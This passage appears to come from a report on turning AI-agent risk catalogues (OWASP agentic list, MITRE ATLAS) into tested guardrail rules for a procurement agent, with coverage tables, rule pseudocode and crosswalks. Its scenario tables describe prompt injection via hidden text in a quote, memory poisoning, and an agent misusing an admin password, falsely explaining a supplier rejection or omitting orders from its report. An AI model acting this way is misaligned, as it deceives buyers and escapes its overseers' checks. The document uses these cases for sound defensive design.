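MITRE's product evaluations come closer to tested coverage. Each year since 2018, MITRE has imitated a known group of attackers and recorded how products responded to each step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) explains that the evaluations distinguish steps a product merely recorded from steps it also put into context, for example by identifying the attacker's intention. A guardrail for agents needs the same distinction, because a log entry for a deleted database is of little use if nobody recognises the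 deletion as an attack. The evaluations haven't ended the misuse of percentages. Virkud and colleagues found 12 vendors that advertised their results, although MITRE advises buyers to look at the details of each detection.

### Claims about ATLAS

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured detection against MITRE ATLAS in a similar way. The two closest papers don't involve attacking an AI system to find out what a monitor detects. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) turns the links between ATLAS techniques and mitigations into rules for assessing an organisation's risk from evidence about its controls. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) counts the data sources that ATT&CK lists for each of 333 techniques, then matches the techniques to ATLAS. MITRE publishes explicit cross-references for only 33 of those techniques, so the other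 matches are the paper's own inferences.

Vendors still publish ATLAS coverage percentages. Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026), from a company that sells AI red teaming and guardrails, claims direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics and 83% of "key techniques". The map dates from February 2026 but uses an ATLAS release with 66 techniques, 18 fewer than the November 2025 release. The 83% is also calculated only over the techniques that somebody selected as "key". The figures may be accurate on their own terms, but they come from a mapping of product features, so a buyer would still have to ask for test results.

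### Why teams still use coverage matrices

A matrix with no test results can still show a team where it has no defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts published defences into a grid of 28 cells, by the part of the agent under attack and how the attack unfolds over time. Seven cells have no defences, although attacks have been documented in three of them. The filled cells are less conclusive, according to the survey, because they record only claimed coverage. None of the defences listed against the slowest class of attack has been tested against it, because no benchmark for such attacks exists.

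An empty row is therefore usually better evidence of a gap than a full row is of coverage. It isn't conclusive, because a rule that covers the row may be tagged elsewhere, as with the two `nslookup` rules. But a team can check for such rules in an afternoon, which is much less work than testing every full row.

Matrices also help people decide what to buy. Each of the three products that Virkud and colleagues studied had rules for about half of the 191 techniques, and together they had rules for 138, or 72%. A consultant could use those figures to recommend a second product, but the recommendation would be stronger if the additional techniques mattered to the company and the new rules weren't just low-risk ones.

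Governments and trainers use coverage in this practical way. The Western Australian government's WA SOC publishes a high-level self-assessment for organisations, *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, and expects service providers to report their detection coverage every month. A SANS Institute scorecard rates data quality, event visibility and ATT&CK coverage separately, so a team can tell whether it lacks rules or the logs to run them on. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends that defenders record which techniques they can detect and how they rank them, then test their defences regularly with libraries of simulated attacks.

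The choice of count can change where the money goes. Suppose a company has these results for two entries on the agent list:

| Entry | Rules with this tag | Scenarios with a disposition | Scenarios whose control passed a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | 8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ASI09 Human trust | 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The company handles ASI09 (human-trust attacks) entirely through procedures, such as phoning the supplier before paying into a new account. It tested that procedure by sending its own staff a fake request. A map coloured by the number of rules would show ASI06 (memory poisoning) in green and ASI09 in red, and a manager might spend the next budget on software against human-trust attacks. The test results suggest spending it on defences against memory poisoning instead, unless the one ASI09 scenario without a passed test could do far more damage than a false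 memory.

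## Converting a catalogue into a policy set without losing entries

The manager with the coloured map would have spent money on the wrong entry because the map showed only rules, which left out a phone call to a supplier. A company can avoid that mistake by keeping a table with a row for every scenario, including scenarios that have no rule.

Koch's method covers part of the work. It turns a requirement from a standard into a control in five steps: extract the objective, write it as a tuple, rate it for runtime enforcement, assign it to a layer of the system, and name the evidence and the owner. The method assumes that somebody has already stated what they want. A team that starts from a catalogue therefore needs extra steps at the beginning, as well as a step for testing. The whole procedure might look like this:

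1. Fix the edition. Record the catalogue's name, edition and date, and copy every entry into the table.
2. List the tools the agent can call, the data it can read and the identities it can use.
3. Split each entry into scenarios for this agent.
4. Decide whether a monitor could recognise each scenario and stop it in time, using Koch's criteria or similar ones.
5. Give each scenario a disposition and a reason.
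6. Write a rule for each scenario that needs one.
7. Test each control.
8. Enter what remains in the risk register, with an owner and a review date.

Every entry in the table needs a disposition and a reason, even if it seems irrelevant. If the agent works alone, the team can accept ASI07 (insecure messages between agents) with the reason "no other agents", but it should set a review date because somebody may connect a second agent later.

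The team can check for losses by counting. If ten entries went in at step 1, ten must still be there at step 8, along with every scenario from step 3. If Yu and colleagues had listed every clause of the retail policy this way, the two clauses their compiler missed would have shown up as empty rows.

People who hold any of the three views can use the table. Those who want a runtime check for everything can turn as many scenarios as possible into rules, but they have to record why the remaining scenarios have no rule. Those who prefer review get a register whose rows describe concrete events. A team that works from permitted actions can write its permissions right after step 2, then use the scenarios as test cases.

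### From the agent's tools to its scenarios

Koch's case study is a procurement agent that can search approved vendor catalogues, retrieve contract data, compare quotes, draft purchase orders, and send approval requests or messages to vendors. It has no payment tool, so a false memory can't make it pay the wrong bank account, although a wrong order may still lead someone else to pay.

Step 2 is also the easiest time to remove tools. Koch notes that a list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials. OWASP's September announcement offers some support for starting here. It quotes Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity, who says the experts' ranking and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

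To find scenarios, the team can combine the causes in an entry's definition with the agent's abilities. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 (tool misuse) as the result of ambiguous prompts, too much privilege or poisoned inputs. Three causes and five abilities make 15 combinations, such as:

- Ambiguous prompt, purchase orders: an employee asks for "chairs for the new floor", and the agent orders 500 instead of 50.
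- Too much privilege, contract data: the agent reads the legal department's settlement agreements while looking for a price.
- Poisoned input, vendor messages: hidden text in a quote leads the agent to tell one supplier what another supplier charges.

Many of the 15 will be implausible or duplicate each other. The team can stop when new scenarios no longer call for new controls. It should also consider permitted actions, such as the order for 500 chairs, because many of the most damaging cases involve something the agent was technically allowed to do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*.

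A scenario may fit several entries. The leaked price, for example, belongs under ASI01 (goal hijack) as much as ASI02. The team should give each scenario one row and list any other entries beside it, since duplicate rows would inflate later counts.

### Koch's five requirements

The imaginary company in the case study has five requirements of its own. Koch rates each one for runtime enforcement and chooses where the control should go.

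| Requirement | Runtime enforceability | Where the control goes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | high | a restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor's ID before each order | signed trace of the lookup, the decision and the order |
| Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval | high | an approval gate at runtime | approval token, requester, time, approval log |
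| The agent may use only the systems that procurement needs | high to medium | limited credentials, and a runtime check for particular tools | issued permissions, access logs, refused actions |
| Supplier ranking should be fair, explainable and contestable | low | the design of the ranking, an audit, and human review of exceptions | audit report, explanation template, exception register |
| Every action that changes a record must be attributable and replayable | medium to high | logging at runtime, storage and replay afterwards | full trace from request to result |

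The EUR 5,000 limit is Koch's illustration and does not come from any ISO or NIST text. Most of the requirements need controls in more than one place. For example, the restricted directory hides most unapproved vendors from the agent, and the ID check catches any that reach the agent another way, such as by email.

By default, Koch sends a decision to a person if it is ambiguous, has a high impact or lacks a clear rule. This default is sensible for a few orders a week, but a team that used it for every doubtful scenario would soon overload its reviewers.

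None of OWASP's ten agent entries is about fairness to suppliers, so a table built only from that list would have no row for the fourth requirement. A company should therefore add its own requirements to the first column, along with the catalogue's entries.

### The ten entries applied to one agent

The next table applies the agent list to this agent. The scenarios and counts are invented, and they assume that a stockroom agent can also send requests to this agent. Each row shows one scenario in full, and the last column gives the total number of scenarios for that entry. "Block" includes holding an action until a person approves it.

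| Entry | Example scenario | Disposition | Reason | Block / detect / constrain / review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Hidden text in a quote asks for delivery to a private address | block | the company has a short list of delivery sites | 2 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 | detect | software can flag an unusual quantity but doesn't know what the employee meant | 3 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
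| ASI03 Identity and privilege | The agent finds an administrator's password and tries to open the payroll system | block, in the network | the agent's machine needs to reach only the procurement systems | 2 / 0 / 1 / 0 |
| ASI04 Supply chain | A trusted toolmaker ships a harmful update | review | the update has a valid signature, so an engineer has to test it before release | 1 / 0 / 0 / 1 |
| ASI05 Code execution | A supplier's spreadsheet contains code, and the agent runs it | constrain by design | the agent doesn't need to run code, so the team removes that ability | 0 / 0 / 2 / 0 |
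| ASI06 Memory poisoning | A false memory says a supplier now takes orders at a new email address | block | the right address is in the vendor record, which the agent can't edit | 1 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
| ASI07 Messages between agents | An outsider forges a request for 30 laptops from the stockroom agent | block | genuine requests carry a signature | 1 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | The stock database wrongly shows zero for every item, and the agent reorders everything overnight | block | a nightly cap on orders works whatever caused the fault | 1 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
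| ASI09 Human trust | The agent gives a false reason for rejecting a supplier, and the buyer believes it | review | the delivery records that would disprove it are on paper | 0 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent leaves an order out of its weekly report | constrain by design | the host program can write the report from its own log | 1 / 0 / 1 / 1 |

The reasons matter as much as the dispositions. In the ASI03 scenario, a check by the identity service might not stop the agent, because the service would receive an administrator's valid password. The network check doesn't depend on whose password the agent uses. An engineer who later saw only the word "block" might move the rule to the identity service, where it would be useless.

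An alert gives a buyer the chance to cancel a mistaken order before delivery. It may add little for the chairs, because 500 chairs at EUR 60 each would cost EUR 30,000 and the order would wait for approval anyway. But 500 packs of printer paper at EUR 5 each would cost EUR 2,500, so the same tenfold mistake would stay under the approval limit.

### Two rules in full

In plain-language pseudocode, Koch's tuple for the approved-vendor requirement also has to cover the case where the list is unavailable:

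```
RULE approved-vendors-only
  actor      procurement agent
  action     create a purchase order
  resource   the vendor record
  condition  the vendor's ID is on the approved list
  decision   true: allow
             false, or the list is unavailable: deny
  evidence   signed trace of the lookup, decision and order
  owner      procurement department
```

The rule compares ID numbers because names are easy to imitate. Someone could register "Northgate Supplies Ltd" to resemble an approved vendor called "Northgate Supply Ltd", but the new company would have a different ID.

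The approval gate takes more care, because an agent could split a purchase into several orders below the limit. This version adds up recent orders:

```
RULE approval-above-5000-euros
  actor      procurement agent
  action     create a purchase order
  resource   the purchasing budget
  condition  total = this order
                   + orders to the same vendor in the last
                     7 days that nobody has approved
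  decision   total is 5,000 euros or less: allow
             a valid approval covers this exact order: allow
             otherwise: hold, and ask an approver who did
                        not request the purchase
             no answer within 2 working days: deny
  evidence   approval token, requester, time, approval log
  owner      head of procurement
```

An order goes ahead only if both rules allow it. Suppose the agent orders laptops for EUR 3,200 from an approved vendor on Monday and proposes a second order for EUR 2,900 from the same vendor on Wednesday. Wednesday's order passes the vendor rule, but the two orders total EUR 6,100, so the approval rule holds it. A manager approves the order, and the guardrail stores the approval with the vendor, the items and the amount. If the agent then changes the quantity, the approval no longer matches and the guardrail holds the order again.

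An agent that waited eight days between orders, or split the purchase between two vendors, would get both orders past the seven-day window. A 30-day window would catch more split purchases, but it would also hold more routine orders from vendors the company uses every week.

### Testing the rules and counting the results

Most of the test cases follow from the pseudocode. An order for exactly EUR 5,000 should pass, because Koch's requirement covers only purchases above that amount, and an order for EUR 5,000.01 should wait. The team can also try to reuse an approval on a different order, have a requester try to approve their own purchase, and switch off the vendor list to check that the agent can't order anything while the list is down.

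Passing these cases shows that the rules work as written. Koch proposes broader questions about a control, including whether it preserves the meaning of the original requirement, how many harmless actions it stops, and whether an outsider could later establish which rule ran. Koch also counts a badly placed runtime rule as a design failure, even if it runs correctly. The earlier limit on how far a supplier can drop in the rankings would not preserve the meaning of its original requirement, however well it ran.

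The ten rows contain 26 scenarios. The team blocks 12, detects 6, constrains 5 by design and reviews 3. Suppose it has written a separate rule for each blocked scenario, nine of the 12 rules have passed their tests, and nobody has tested the other controls yet. The company could report any of these figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a disposition | 26 ÷ 26 | 100% |
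| Entries with a blocking rule | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Blocking rules that passed their tests | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Scenarios with a blocking rule | 12 ÷ 26 | 46% |
| Scenarios whose control passed a test | 9 ÷ 26 | 35% |

The 100% means only that the team has made a decision about every entry on its list. The 35% is the best single measure of the protection the company has demonstrated, but the other 65% isn't necessarily unprotected. For example, ASI05 has no blocking rule and no passed test, but an agent that can't run code is probably safer from that risk than from any other on the list.

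The team can raise the 35% by testing the other 14 controls. To test ASI05, an engineer can send the agent a spreadsheet containing harmless code and confirm that nothing runs. To test an alert, the engineer can place an odd order and time how long a buyer takes to respond. If all 14 passed, the figure would rise to 88%, leaving only the three failed rules.

Those three rules need attention first. A scenario marked "block" with a failed rule is more dangerous than one marked "review", because people may assume the software is handling it. The team should mark the scenario "review" until the rule works. If the rule against duplicate orders fails, for instance, a buyer could approve or reject any second order for the same goods within a week.

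All 14 scenarios without a blocking rule also need a row in the register. The six alerts need someone to answer them. The five design measures need an owner because another team may want to restore what the first team removed. The three reviewed scenarios need a full row with a measure and thresholds, like the one for supplier rankings described earlier.

### Merging several lists

Most companies have to work with several lists. A crosswalk matches the entries of one list to those of another, or to controls, so a team doesn't have to start again with each list. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 entries from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act.

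IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, now called AI Atlas Nexus, helps users make such matches. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes nine taxonomies that the software stores in one graph of linked risks. A user describes a planned system, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, and a language model picks out the likely risks for the user to review. For each risk, the software shows related risks from other taxonomies alongside the linked detectors and actions.

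According to IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, the software can propose matches for a new list by comparing the texts' meanings or asking a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM considers it essential that a person verify the matches. Each match also has a type. In IBM's definitions, a close match links two very similar concepts, a broad or narrow match links a general concept to a more specific one, and a related match shows only some association.

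A match that is only "related" can hide a gap. The Atlas page on hallucination that Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce lists "Overreliance", from an early edition of the OWASP LLM list, as a related risk. Hallucination is a model producing something false, while overreliance is a person trusting a model too much. A company could install a fact-checking filter for hallucination, follow the link and mark overreliance as handled, while its purchasing staff kept approving orders without reading them.

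Many-to-many matches make this mistake easier. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) try to cover AI risks and legal duties with one short list of controls. They work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They wrote at least one control for each of about 50 risk scenarios, then merged the resulting 100-plus controls into 41 because many overlapped. Each of the 41 applies to 4.1 scenarios on average, and the control for adversarial testing applies to eight.

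The short list saves a lot of duplicated work. A company can document a system once and use the document for the EU AI Act, the Colorado AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. But the framework also links its documentation control to the scenario "over or underreliance and unsafe use". Good documentation may help a careful buyer, but it will do little for one who approves orders without reading them. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that every linked control has more than a negligible effect, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured its size.

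They handle part of the problem through "configurations", the specific tasks that a control requires in a particular case. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, maps to a general control on fairness testing, but the law requires a calculation of disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups. The configuration has to include that calculation, because a company that tested fairness another way would have the right control and still break the law.

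Eisenberg and colleagues also found a missing control when they mapped the framework to a second list, the requirements of the Colorado AI Act. The framework had controls for 13 of the 14 requirements they listed, but not for the duty to disclose any algorithmic discrimination that a company discovers in a high-risk system. It covered privacy breaches and content policy violations but not incidents in general, so they added a general incident response mechanism as the 42nd control. If they had accepted the privacy control as a loose match, they would probably have missed the gap. The new control meets the duty only if a company configures it to disclose discrimination.

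Apart from the Colorado mapping, this validation relied mainly on interviews with six or seven colleagues, and no independent reviewer has checked whether the controls achieve compliance.

For the procurement agent, it is safest to carry scenarios across a crosswalk but never dispositions. With a close match, the team can reuse the scenarios after a quick check. With a broad or narrow match, it can reuse the scenarios that overlap and write new ones for the rest. With a related match, it should use the match only as a prompt to reconsider the entry.

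Suppose the company adds a broader risk list with an entry on unfair output, and somebody proposes a related match to ASI09 because both involve misleading a buyer. If the team treats the match as close, the new entry inherits ASI09's controls, none of which compares how the agent ranks small and large suppliers. If the team writes a new scenario instead, the table grows to 27 rows and tested coverage falls from 35% to 33%, which is more accurate because the company was already running that risk.

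A good crosswalk also lists the entries that have no match. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the AIUC-1 standard to the agent list in both directions and names eight priority areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity and runtime containment. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* states that listing a crosswalk there doesn't imply that either resource fully covers the other.

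### Comparing a new edition with the old one

A new edition of a catalogue can change what an entry covers without changing the number of entries, so the team has to compare definitions as well as titles. According to Real Python, the 2026 OWASP LLM list renamed "system prompt leakage" and widened the entry to cover any context hidden from users that an attacker can read back. A filter that searches answers for the text of the system prompt would still pass its old test but could miss a confidential contract that the agent had retrieved.

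Recording a risk's number without its edition is also risky. "LLM09" meant overreliance in the early edition on IBM's page, but the ninth risk in SC Media's list for 2026 is weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. A new owner who saw only "LLM09" in a register row might look up the current list and conclude that the row concerned document retrieval.

A change in an entry's rank doesn't require a new rule, though it may affect which failed rule the team repairs first. Removed entries need more care. For example, the 2025 edition dropped model theft, but a company that trains its own models can still have them stolen, so it should keep the row until the row's owner closes it and gives a reason.

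### Trying out a rule before it blocks anything

Koch's possible decisions include "log only", in which the guardrail records what it would have done and lets the action through. A trial in this mode shows how a rule would affect ordinary work. Suppose the vendor rule runs in log-only mode for four weeks. The agent creates 600 orders, and the rule would have denied 24 of them. A buyer checks all 24:

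- 17 went to new branches of approved vendors, and the branches had their own ID numbers.
- 5 were legitimate single purchases from vendors outside the list.
- 2 should never have gone through.

If the team had started by blocking, 22 of the 24 refusals would have stopped legitimate work, and staff might have demanded that the rule be turned off. Now the team can add the branch numbers to the list, which removes 17 of the false refusals, and decide separately what to do about the other five.

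The trial also let two bad orders through. That may be tolerable because a buyer can usually cancel an order, but a log-only trial of a rule against deleting a database would be reckless. For actions that nobody can undo, the team can test the rule on old logs and require human approval in the meantime. The trial also needs an end date, or the rule may stay in log-only mode for years while the table lists it as "block".

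### Exceptions that expire

The five single purchases need exceptions. One might have been catering for a trade fair, from a company the buyers will never use again. Each exception should name the vendor, the maximum amount, the reason, the person who granted it and the last day it applies. The guardrail can check that date with each order, so the exception ends even if everybody has forgotten about it.

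Without end dates, five exceptions every four weeks would add up to 65 in a year, each for a vendor that an attacker could imitate or take over. If each exception lasted four weeks, only about five would be open at any time. A vendor that keeps needing exceptions should probably go through the normal approval process instead.

Koch assigns exceptions, ownership and thresholds to the governance layer. In practice, the head of procurement grants exceptions, rather than the engineers. The number of exception requests is also useful to the rule's owner, because a sudden rise may mean that the approved list is out of date.

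### Moving a row from the register to a rule

Some scenarios are in the register only because the guardrail lacks certain information. Each of these rows should name the missing information so that the row's owner can check at every review whether it has become available.

Suppose, for example, that the agent gives a buyer a false reason for rejecting a small supplier, saying that it delivered late four times out of ten. The warehouse keeps its delivery notes on paper, so a guardrail can't check the claim, and the company relies on a quarterly audit. A year later, the warehouse starts entering delivery dates in a database. The team can now write a rule that compares any delivery figure in the agent's explanation with the database and holds the explanation back if they differ. The rule goes through the same log-only trial and tests as the others before it blocks anything.

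The register row should stay open, with a narrower scenario. The agent could still give a true figure and leave out that the larger supplier was late six times out of ten. Once the rule handles false numbers, auditors can concentrate on omissions like this.

A row sometimes has to move back to "review" because its rule has stopped working. If the warehouse renames the date field in its database, for example, the rule may find nothing to compare, and an explanation with a false figure would reach the buyer again. The team can catch this by sending a planted false figure through the system every month. If the guardrail lets it through, the row returns to "review" and the audit covers false figures again until an engineer repairs the rule.
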